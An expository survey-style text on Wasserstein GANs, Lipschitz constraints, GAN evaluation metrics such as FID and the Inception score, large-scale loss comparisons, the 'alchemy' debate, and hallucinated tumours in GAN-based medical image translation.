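Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope with *weight clipping*. After each update, the program resets any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any below −0.01 to −0.01. Networks with bounded weights have bounded slopes, although the bound K depends on the design and is usually unknown. The best K-Lipschitz critic would measure K times the distance, and a constant factor doesn't change which way the generator should move.

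Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the Lipschitz condition. If the limit is high, the weights take a long time to reach it, which slows the critic's training. If the limit is low, the gradient can vanish in a deep network. They kept clipping because it was easy and already worked well, and the simple alternatives they had tried made little difference.

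*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated these faults of weight clipping. In a 12-layer critic with weights limited to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. If every layer halves the gradient, 12 layers reduce it to 1/4,096 of its size. On simple two-dimensional data, clipped critics also learned very crude functions that missed much of the data's shape, and their weights piled up at the two ends of the permitted range.

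### Did the loss track image quality?

Arjovsky and colleagues claimed that their method made training more stable and gave a loss that goes down as the pictures improve. Such a loss would be very useful, because researchers otherwise had to keep looking at samples to see whether a run was working.

"Wasserstein GAN" reports experiments on photographs of bedrooms. With two different generators, the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance fell as the pictures got better. In a run made to fail with high learning rates, both the estimate and the pictures stayed the same. For ordinary GANs, the estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence often remained close to log 2 or rose, even while the pictures improved.

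Arjovsky and colleagues cautioned that the loss couldn't be used to compare models with different critics, and that they didn't know how close it was to the true Wasserstein distance. Gulrajani and colleagues later found that when they trained on only 1,000 images of digits, the critic's estimates for training images and new ones diverged, a sign that it was overfitting.

To compare the stability of ordinary and Wasserstein GANs, Arjovsky and colleagues trained both with three generators: a DCGAN, a version without batch normalisation and with far fewer weights, and a plain fully connected network. Both methods worked with the DCGAN. With the smaller version, the ordinary GAN failed to learn, while the Wasserstein GAN still produced images of bedrooms. With the fully connected network, the ordinary GAN's images lost much of their variety. They saw no mode collapse in any Wasserstein run,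 but they judged this by eye. The Wasserstein GAN was sometimes unstable with Adam or a high learning rate, so they switched to an optimiser without momentum.

### The one-centred gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's slope. The method, WGAN-GP, adds this term to the loss that the critic minimises:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}}f(\hat{x})\|-1)^2\big],\qquad \hat{x}=\varepsilon x+(1-\varepsilon)G(z).$$

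The point x̂ lies on the straight line between a real picture and a fake, at a position set by ε, a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero when the slope at x̂ has a size of 1, λ when the size is 0, and 4λ when it is 3. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" uses λ = 10 in all its experiments.

The Lipschitz condition only requires the slope to be at most 1, so it doesn't justify penalising gentler slopes. Gulrajani and colleagues proved that the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines joining real and generated points when they are paired to make the average distance between them as small as possible. Nobody knows those pairs for photographs, so the program pairs real pictures and fakes at random, and the proof doesn't apply to random pairs. Penalising only slopes above 1 worked slightly less well in their tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

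They then drew 200 random network designs, varying the depth (4 to 20 layers), number of filters, type of unit and use of normalisation. They trained each one on 32 × 32 pixel ImageNet pictures, once as an ordinary GAN and once as a WGAN-GP. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score passed a threshold. For comparison, their standard DCGAN scored 7.24.

| Threshold | Only ordinary GAN succeeded | Only WGAN-GP succeeded | Both | Neither |
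|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 192 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

At a threshold of 5, WGAN-GP succeeded with 189 designs and the ordinary GAN with 42. This is strong evidence that WGAN-GP works with a much wider range of networks, at least of this kind, though Gulrajani and colleagues pointed out that the designs were not a representative sample of all useful ones.

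The test doesn't show which part of WGAN-GP was responsible. Besides its different loss, WGAN-GP also had a gradient penalty, different Adam settings and a different kind of normalisation in the critic, because batch normalisation doesn't suit a penalty that treats each picture separately. The most informative comparison would have been an ordinary GAN with a gradient penalty, which Gulrajani and colleagues suggested trying in future work.

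With the same network design, WGAN-GP's pictures were about as good as an ordinary GAN's, and it took longer to train than DCGAN. Its advantage was that it could train better designs. One of these raised the record Inception score on CIFAR-10 without labels from 7.72 to 7.86. On bedroom pictures, WGAN-GP was the only one of four methods to train every design tested, including a pair of 101-layer networks, with one set of settings.

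### Spectral normalisation

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, limited the slope by controlling each layer directly. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. The *spectral norm* σ(W) is the most by which that matrix can stretch any input:

$$\sigma(W)=\max_{h\ne0}\frac{\|Wh\|}{\|h\|}.$$

If one layer can stretch its input threefold and the next twofold, the two together can stretch it at most sixfold. ReLU units never increase a difference, so the slope of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. *Spectral normalisation* divides every matrix by its own spectral norm, so each factor becomes 1 and the slope can't exceed 1 anywhere. WGAN-GP checks the slope only at sampled points, which move as the generator changes. (Convolutional layers complicate the calculation, so for them the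 limit holds only up to a constant factor.)

Computing the spectral norm exactly at every update would be slow. Miyato and colleagues estimated it by *power iteration*, which starts with a random vector u and repeats two steps:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^{\top}u}{\|W^{\top}u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}.$$

The estimate of σ(W) is then u^⊤Wv. Each multiplication strengthens the part of the vector that the matrix stretches most, so the vector turns towards that direction. If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and the other by 1, and u starts halfway between them, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two.

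The weights change only slightly at each training step, so the program can keep u and continue from there. One round per update was enough. This takes little computation compared with WGAN-GP's penalty, which needs an additional pass through the network to compute the slope.

Miyato and colleagues also explained why clipping produces crude critics. When every weight has the same limit, a layer produces its largest output when all the weights reach that limit in a matching pattern, which makes all its outputs measure the same feature. Spectral normalisation limits only the most a layer can stretch an input, so the layer can still use many features. Consistent with this explanation, clipping concentrated most of the stretching in a few directions in the first five layers of the trained networks, while spectral normalisation spread it more widely.

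They kept the non-saturating loss. Their argument for limiting the slope didn't involve the Wasserstein distance, only the fact that the optimal discriminator's logit, log p_data − log p_g, can be infinitely steep. These are their CIFAR-10 results for networks of the same type, with the best training settings they found for each method:

| Slope control | Loss | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
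|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | Non-saturating | 6.41 | 42.6 |
| Gradient penalty | Wasserstein | 6.68 | 40.2 |
| Gradient penalty | Non-saturating | 6.93 | 37.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | Non-saturating | 7.42 | 29.3 |
| Spectral normalisation | Hinge | 7.58 | 25.5 |

(The hinge loss stops rewarding the discriminator once it scores a real picture above 1 or a fake below −1.)

The second and third rows provide the comparison missing from the test with 200 designs. The gradient penalty worked slightly better with the ordinary loss than with the Wasserstein loss. This is only one comparison on one dataset, but it gives no sign that the Wasserstein loss was responsible for the improvement.

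Spectral normalisation also worked with high learning rates and strong momentum, where WGAN-GP failed. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, a GAN without normalisation collapsed early in training, while one with spectral normalisation kept improving and produced recognisable pictures. Orthonormal regularisation, which pushes a layer to stretch all directions equally, had a marginally better FID than spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 (29.0) but stopped improving early on ImageNet. *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021) reports that spectral normalisation greatly improved samples with several losses.

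### Do Wasserstein GANs measure the Wasserstein distance?

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They first tested whether a WGAN-GP critic can measure this distance, using two fixed collections of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, for which a computer can find the optimal transport plan exactly. The true distance between the collections was 41.21.

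They then trained a critic on these collections for 300,000 steps, a much easier task than in a real GAN, where the critic gets only a few updates before the generator changes. They divided its estimate by the steepest slope they found, to correct for critics that broke the Lipschitz condition. The corrected estimate was about a tenth of the true distance, and changing the network, batch size, learning rate or penalty did not fix the error. On a two-dimensional ring of eight clusters, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the critic's estimate.

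An estimate that is always ten times too small could still guide the generator correctly, and a few unusually steep spots could account for part of the error. A stronger test is whether a more accurate estimate produces better images. Anton Mallasto and colleagues developed a critic based on the *c-transform*, which doesn't need a slope limit and closely approximates the Wasserstein distance between two batches. When Stanczuk and colleagues used this critic to train a generator on celebrity faces, the results were very blurry, whereas WGAN-GP produced realistic faces despite estimating the distance poorly.

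WGAN-GP's loss did not fall in this experiment either, even though the faces it generated improved. The claim that the loss tracks image quality, which was true for bedroom images, is therefore unreliable. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) still lists this correlation as a benefit, but also notes that an accurate estimate would need impossibly large batches.

### Why a better estimate gives worse pictures

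One cause is batch size. In d dimensions, the error in the distance estimated from n samples shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so in 20 dimensions, halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues used 20 dimensions because other research had suggested a similar figure for photographs in collections such as CIFAR-10. They drew pairs of batches from the same 20-dimensional bell curve, so the true distance was zero. The estimated distance was far from zero even with batches of 10,000, and they estimated that an error of 0.1 would require over 10^20 samples.

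The error also gives a worse generator a better loss. In a bell curve with 100 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, a typical point is about 10 units from the centre but about 14 from another random point. A small batch that repeats the average is therefore closer to the data than a batch of genuine samples. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect with celebrity faces. A batch containing only the average face was 47.91 from a typical real batch, a batch of blurry cluster averages was 39.44 away, and a second real batch was further away than either. A perfect generator would therefore have had a worse loss than one that always produced the average face.

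Larger batches might not be enough to fix this. Stanczuk and colleagues tried a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples, and the pictures were still blurry. They also removed the critic and computed the smoothed distance exactly for each batch, with the same result. They suspected that the problem was comparing pictures pixel by pixel, because two photographs of the same person in different light can be further apart on this measure than photographs of two different things.

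These experiments are consistent with the Wasserstein distance having the correct minimum. The distance between complete distributions is zero only when they match, so a sufficiently flexible generator that could minimise it exactly would reproduce the data. But training uses only batches, and minimising the distance between batches favours blurry samples.

### A working remedy with a doubtful explanation

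The slope limit is the part of the original argument that has held up best. Arjovsky and colleagues reasoned that a critic with a bounded slope can't change abruptly between real and fake samples and stay flat on both sides, so it gives the generator a useful direction. This reasoning doesn't require the critic to measure any distance. Stanczuk and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on the ring of eight clusters and found that it did better with a discriminator that was 1-Lipschitz by construction than with an unrestricted one, even though the limit has no theoretical connection to the Jensen-Shannon divergence that the ordinary loss is supposed to measure. Kodali, Fedus and their colleagues had already suggested in 2017 that gradient penalties helped whatever the loss.

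The slope that a penalty targets also matters, so the slope limit isn't a complete explanation either. The Dirac-GAN converges with a zero-centred penalty but not with WGAN-GP's.

The wrong explanation pointed researchers towards the wrong improvement. If Wasserstein GANs worked by estimating the distance, a more accurate critic should have produced better faces, but it produced blurry ones. The slope-limit explanation suggested that researchers should keep whichever loss worked best and find a more reliable limit that took less computation, as Miyato and colleagues had done with spectral normalisation.

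## Did the new variants beat the original?

To show that a new GAN is better than the 2014 original, researchers have to score both, but GANs don't provide a likelihood to use as the score. Researchers have tried several substitutes, each with faults that can change which method appears to win.

### Parzen-window estimates

Goodfellow and colleagues scored their first GAN with Parzen-window estimates, which center a small bell curve on each generated picture. Theis and colleagues tested this method on a bell curve fitted to patches of 6 by 6 pixels, for which the true log-likelihood was known. Even with patches this small, about 1/22 the size of an MNIST digit, the estimate stayed far from the true value, and getting close would have taken an unrealistic number of samples.

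A poor estimate might still put models in the right order, so they also compared scores on MNIST:

| Source of the pictures | Parzen-window score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training digits | 243 |
| k-means averages | 313 |

The last entry comes from a very crude model, which uses the k-means algorithm to sort the training digits into 10,000 groups of similar ones and outputs the average of a random group. It gives any picture other than these 10,000 averages a probability of zero, so its true log-likelihood is minus infinity. Yet it scored 70 nats higher than real digits, probably because an average tends to be closer to a new digit than another real digit is. (Small batches distort the Wasserstein distance in the same way.) The GAN's 11-nat lead in 2014 is therefore very weak evidence that it modelled digits better than its rivals.

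Theis and colleagues also examined the usual check for memorisation, which shows the nearest training picture beside each generated one. They found that shifting a training picture by two pixels could change which picture counted as nearest, so a generator that stored slightly shifted copies could pass the check.

Theis and colleagues advised against Parzen-window estimates in 2015, but some researchers kept using them. *Adversarial Data Programming* (2018) reports a score of 344 on MNIST as an improvement on other GANs, although this is about 100 nats higher than Theis and colleagues measured for real digits. The score depends on the width of the window, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. *Unpriortized Autoencoder For Image Generation* (2019) also compares models this way. By then, annealed importance sampling offered a more accurate way to estimate likelihood. It was about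 a hundred times as accurate, according to the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), but it requires treating each generated picture as the centre of a bell curve, which a GAN's generator does not do.

### The Inception score and FID

The Inception score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Let p(y|x) be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the categories for one generated picture, and p(y) their average over all generated pictures. The score is

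$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

With ten categories, the score is 10 if the classifier is certain about every picture and the pictures cover all ten equally. It is 5 if they cover only five equally, and 1 if the generator always draws the same category or the classifier always gives all ten categories equal probability. But a generator that repeats one perfect picture for each category also gets 10. The formula doesn't use real pictures, so it cannot measure whether the generated ones resemble the data.

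The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does compare the two. The program takes 2,048 numbers for each picture from one of the classifier's last layers. It computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. It does this once for real pictures (r) and once for generated ones (g), then calculates

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

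where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation σ, this would be (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². Suppose the real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right spread but a mean of 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25. So does one with the right mean but only half the spread, although the first produces the wrong pictures and the second produces too little variety. A generator whose feature is always either −1 or 1, equally often, gets a perfect 0, because FID depends only on means and covariances.

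In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested FID before using it to compare GANs. FID rose sharply when they removed whole categories from a set of real pictures, so it detects mode dropping. On celebrity faces, FID ranked models in nearly the same order when computed with a different classifier. Even real pictures score above zero in a finite sample. Compared with 10,000 test pictures, real training pictures scored about 1.3 on MNIST and 5.2 on CIFAR-10.

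Neither score can detect copying. Lucic and colleagues pointed out that a "memory GAN" that only stored the training pictures would score perfectly on both.

### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of generated pictures that look like real data, and *recall* is the share of real data that the generator can produce. A generator that always draws the same flawless face has high precision and almost no recall. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 score of 0.45.

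For photographs, nobody can say exactly which pictures count as real data. Lucic and colleagues therefore made a dataset of grey triangles, for which a program can find the closest valid triangle to any picture. They counted a generated picture towards precision if its squared distance to that triangle was below 0.75. For recall, they searched for the noise vector from which the generator best reproduced each of 1,024 test triangles, and applied the same limit. Because the test triangles were not in the training set, recall can show whether a generator has only memorised that set.

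Recall does not measure proportions. A generator that draws nearly all its triangles pointing upwards still has full recall if some rare noise vector produces each of the others. Three of the same researchers helped to develop a version for ordinary photographs in 2018, and another group published one in 2019. Both have to use samples to estimate where the real data lie.

### What a classifier can learn from generated pictures

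Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every ImageNet training picture with a generated one from the same category, trained a classifier on the result and tested it on real photographs. If the generator had captured the data, the classifier should have been about as accurate as one trained on the real pictures. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had run a similar test on smaller GANs.

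The main GAN in the experiment was BigGAN-deep, then the state of the art. It has a *truncation* setting that replaces extreme noise values with more ordinary ones. Lower settings give cleaner but less varied pictures. For comparison, Ravuri and Vinyals used VQ-VAE-2, a relative of the variational autoencoder. These are their results at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
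|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.1% | 332 | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 339 | 20.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 215 | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 109 | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 43 | 38.1 |
| Real pictures, compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 204 | 8.7 |

At the lowest truncation setting, BigGAN-deep had a better Inception score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on its pictures was right only 5% of the time. FID was also a poor guide. VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep, yet its pictures made better training data. Even the photographs VQ-VAE-2 rebuilt, which looked nearly identical to the originals, had a worse FID than BigGAN-deep's best.

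In the same test, a classifier trained only on BigGAN-deep's pictures misclassified every real photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. Adding those pictures to the real training set raised accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the classifier's top five guesses.

A generator that memorised the training set would also get full marks on this test. The ranking of models depends on the dataset too. On CIFAR-10, two GANs scored 72% and 76%, ahead of a pixel-by-pixel model at 64%. The results best support a warning against using FID to compare different kinds of model. Konstantin Shmelkov and colleagues had found that FID roughly agreed with tests like this one when all the models were GANs. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reported that diffusion models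 had raised the ImageNet figure to 69.2%, so the GANs' shortfall was not a limit on generated data in general.

### Seat belts and bow ties

FID also depends on what its classifier learned to recognise. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured which parts of a picture affected the score most. For portraits, these parts were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for faces or people, so the classifier assigns portraits to categories such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard".

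To see how much this mattered, they counted how often the classifier chose each category for 50,000 real portraits, then selected generated portraits until the counts matched. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70 without improving any picture. When they used features from CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and captions instead of ImageNet, the distance fell only from 2.76 to 2.74. The same selection method lowered FID by 8% to 11% on all five collections they tested, so a new GAN with a 10% better FID may not make better pictures. They also describe a GAN with an ImageNet-trained discriminator that matched StyleGAN2's FID, although people preferred StyleGAN2's pictures.

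### Seven losses and 100 settings each

Lucic and colleagues suspected that many reported improvements came from tuning *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher chooses before training. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher tries 50 settings for the new one and five for the old one. Each of the 55 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the new method has a 50 in 55 chance, or 91%, of getting the top score.

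"Are GANs Created Equal? A Large-Scale Study" compared seven GAN losses and a variational autoencoder on four datasets. Five were the minimax loss, the non-saturating loss, the two Wasserstein versions (WGAN and WGAN-GP) and DRAGAN. The other two were LSGAN, which trains the discriminator with squared error, and BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder. All the GANs used the same network design, similar to DCGAN, except for BEGAN's discriminator.

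For each method and dataset, Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of hyperparameters from wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, could be anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.01. They took the combination with the lowest FID and retrained it 50 times from different random weights. Reproducing the study would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics card. The table shows the average FID and standard deviation over the retrained networks, without outliers:

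| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
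| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

WGAN-GP did much better than the non-saturating loss on faces (30.0 against 55.0), slightly better on CIFAR-10 (55.8 against 58.5) and much worse on MNIST (20.3 against 6.8). Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any newer method consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from 2014.

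Some losses still did better than others. WGAN had a lower average than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, though the difference on MNIST was well within the error. The original minimax loss did worse than the non-saturating one on every dataset. With about 50 runs behind each average, the 3-point gap between WGAN and the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to come from the random starting weights. But each loss had only one search of 100 settings on each dataset, and another search might have found better settings.

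The conclusion makes more sense as a claim about what researchers could detect in practice. Settings that worked well for the non-saturating loss on one dataset tended to work well on the others, while WGAN was more sensitive. Lucic and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the methods when they allowed only a few settings for each. A worse method could also beat a better one if they tried more settings for it.

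Tuning often mattered more than the choice of loss. Tuning WGAN instead of using its recommended settings lowered its FID from 154.5 to 55.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9 to 41.3 on CelebA. The 99-point improvement on CIFAR-10 is 30 times the tuned WGAN's lead over the tuned non-saturating GAN.

On the triangles, the non-saturating GAN and WGAN both reached high precision and recall, but many of the other GANs struggled. Their difficulty with such shapes suggests that a GAN could score well on photographs despite serious failures.

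### How far the comparison goes

The paper's reviewers welcomed the experiment but called its conclusions too strong (NIPS, 2018). One reviewer pointed out that a Wasserstein method seemed to have the lowest FID on every dataset, which the paper did not discuss. Another asked whether searching near each method's recommended settings would have changed the results. Lucic and colleagues replied in the paper that recommended settings often don't exist for a given dataset, and that other researchers had already tuned some popular methods, which could make the comparison unfair.

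A more important limit is that Lucic and colleagues used a single network design. It resembled DCGAN, on which the ordinary loss already worked well. Gulrajani and colleagues had found that WGAN-GP could train a much wider range of networks than the ordinary GAN, and comparing losses on one suitable network can't refute that. Lucic and colleagues also tested only small pictures without category labels, and they acknowledged that larger networks might show larger differences.

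### Losses against slope limits

In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2019), Kurach, Lucic and colleagues used deeper networks and larger pictures, including more than three million photographs of bedrooms. They varied one part of the GAN at a time, starting with how the discriminator was normalised or penalised, then the loss, then the network design. For each version they tried 24 combinations of published settings and up to 240 more that a search program chose based on earlier results. They compared the best 5% of runs so that a single lucky run couldn't decide the outcome.

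Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, consistently improved the pictures with every loss tested. Gradient penalties helped in some cases but needed more tuning. In one comparison using the non-saturating loss, getting an FID below 100 with a gradient penalty meant trying at least six settings, while spectral normalisation gave a better score after two. Combining the two methods could help a little more but required much more computation. No method fully stabilised training.

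Batch normalisation in the discriminator, one of DCGAN's design rules, made the results worse. It may still have been right for DCGAN, which was a much smaller network.

Kurach and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as the default for a new dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced that loss as a practical trick in the first GAN paper, five years earlier. The main improvement since then was spectral normalisation, which limits the discriminator. The study did not test the zero-centred R1 penalty, GANs that take category labels, or very large models such as BigGAN.

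The researchers also found that published scores were hard to compare. Some papers calculated FID against training pictures and others against test pictures, with different sample sizes. These differences could change the result by more than 10%. Papers often didn't explain how a dataset had been cropped or resized, and the published code sometimes differed from the method in the paper. Even with the same data order and starting weights, some graphics-card operations gave slightly different results each time. Preventing this often made training about ten times slower.

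### Was it alchemy?

The argument over such results was part of a wider dispute. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting an award at NIPS. According to Hutson's summary in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Rahimi charged that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others didn't, and had no rigorous way to choose between designs. Rahimi and several collaborators followed the speech with a paper of examples in April 2018.

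In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought demanding theory first was harmful, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly because training wasn't guaranteed to converge.

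The early history of GANs gives this argument some support, because researchers made progress without waiting for a proof that GANs converge. The non-saturating loss began as a heuristic and outlasted many better-motivated alternatives. Radford and colleagues found DCGAN's rules by trial and error, and within about a year most GANs were at least loosely based on that design. The Wasserstein GAN started from a theory, but it worked for a different reason from the one its inventors gave.

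But Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who had shared the award, wanted better experiments more than mathematics, as they explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They did not want the field to slow down, but they objected to treating "beating benchmarks" as the whole of experimental science. LeCun's examples don't address this complaint. An engineer could find out whether a new steam engine used less coal than an old one without knowing any thermodynamics. Lucic and colleagues were asking the same kind of question about GANs, which had often been left unanswered in the papers that introduced new losses.

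Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed GANs among the areas where researchers had credited new methods with gains that came from tuning. They also criticised papers that proposed several changes together without testing which one helped, as Gulrajani and colleagues had done in their test of 200 network designs. They objected, too, to guesses that later papers repeated as established facts, such as the original explanation of batch normalisation.

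Lipton and Steinhardt took seriously a suggestion from some readers of their drafts that a fast, untidy process might find good ideas sooner than a careful one. The 2012 network that began the deep learning boom combined several techniques that had not been tested separately, and some proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile, because the improvement was so large and the experiments took so much computation. This argument is weaker for most new GAN losses, because their gains were small enough that tuning could explain them.

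*Show Your Work* (2019) cites similar findings from other areas of machine learning, where supposedly superior methods were not clearly better than simple baselines. *Position* (2025) argues that leading conferences still accept and sometimes honour flawed papers, and proposes a separate track for refutations.

A researcher can test one new loss fairly without years of computing by training the same network with the old loss, trying the same number of settings for each, and reporting how the scores vary as well as the best score. Training with the old loss roughly doubles the computing the experiment needs.

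## What went wrong when GANs were used in other fields?

Researchers in medicine and physics adopted GANs while machine-learning researchers were still arguing about how to compare them. In those fields, a generated image must be accurate as well as realistic, because someone may base a diagnosis or a measurement on it.

### Tumours added and removed

Doctors often want several kinds of scan of the same patient, but scanning takes time and some scans use radiation. By 2018 several groups had trained GANs to translate one kind into another, such as MRI into CT. CycleGAN was attractive for this because its training didn't require both kinds of scan from the same patients.

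Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, warned that GANs can add a tumour to a healthy patient's scan or erase a real one. The adversarial loss rewards the generator for producing a set of images that resembles the target set, but it does not measure whether each translated scan is true to the patient.

Suppose half of the source scans show a tumour, but only 20% of those in the target collection do. If the generator translates every scan faithfully, the best discriminator gives the scans with tumours a score of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, and the healthy ones 0.62. The generator can therefore reduce its loss by removing tumours. It would have to remove them from 30 of every 100 scans, or 60% of those with tumours, to match the target collection exactly. CycleGAN's round-trip penalty doesn't prevent this, because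 the translated scan can carry hidden information that lets the second generator put the tumour back.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated brain scans. They translated between two types of MRI, FLAIR and T1, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They had 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They used the rest to build 11 training sets, in which the share of target T1 images with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three kinds of network on each set, for 33 networks in all.

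| Network | Training scans | Effect of the share of tumours |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unmatched, with tumours in half of the source scans | More tumours in the target set led to more tumours in the translations |
| Conditional GAN | Matched pairs | Diagnoses were more stable, but the pixel error varied |
| Pixel-by-pixel loss, no discriminator | Matched pairs | The least bias, but large errors on tumours when the training set had none |

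A separate classifier, used in place of a doctor, labelled each translated scan as healthy or not. It was only 80% accurate, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain the trend, because the same classifier labelled the scans from all 33 networks and the change was visible in the images. Tumours also shrank or grew in some translations that the classifier labelled correctly.

Cohen and colleagues called their demonstration a caricature and deliberately made the mismatch extreme, so it can't show how often such errors happen in hospitals. The network without a discriminator also failed, so missing data can cause errors by itself. But better training would not have prevented the CycleGAN's errors, because even a generator that matched its target collection perfectly, which is the goal in the 2014 theory, would change diagnoses whenever the two collections contained different proportions of disease.

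### Errors that look like anatomy

Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated scans directly, but they did not want to discourage researchers from using them to train other programs. Such training can also go wrong. One method trains a *segmentation* network, which outlines tumours on new scans. Researchers take scans on which experts have outlined the tumours, translate them into another type of scan, and train the network on the translations and the original outlines. If the translation has changed a tumour, the outline may no longer fit.

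*Cross-modality (CT-MRI) prior augmented deep learning for robust lung tumor segmentation* (2019) reports that CycleGAN gave tumours the wrong range of brightness when it turned CT scans into MRI scans. The KL divergence between the artificial and real tumours was 1.69, compared with 0.069 for a method that added a loss for preserving tumours. According to *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023), CycleGANs tend to ignore small features such as tumours. Retraining one with identical settings also changed how the tumours looked, and these changes made the segmentation worse.

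Radiologists can usually recognise conventional faults such as streaks. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration use the word *hallucination* for errors plausible enough to pass as real. They point out that finding every hallucination may be impossible without a reference scan, and that hallucinations "must be expected" if a disease is missing from the training data. No processing can recover details that the scanner never measured, so a network may fill the gap with patterns from other patients.

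They also cite a clinical report of a deep-learning system that inserted a false cartilage injury into an MRI scan, but they do not identify the system as a GAN. Neither they nor Cohen and colleagues report a case in which a GAN led doctors to misdiagnose a patient.

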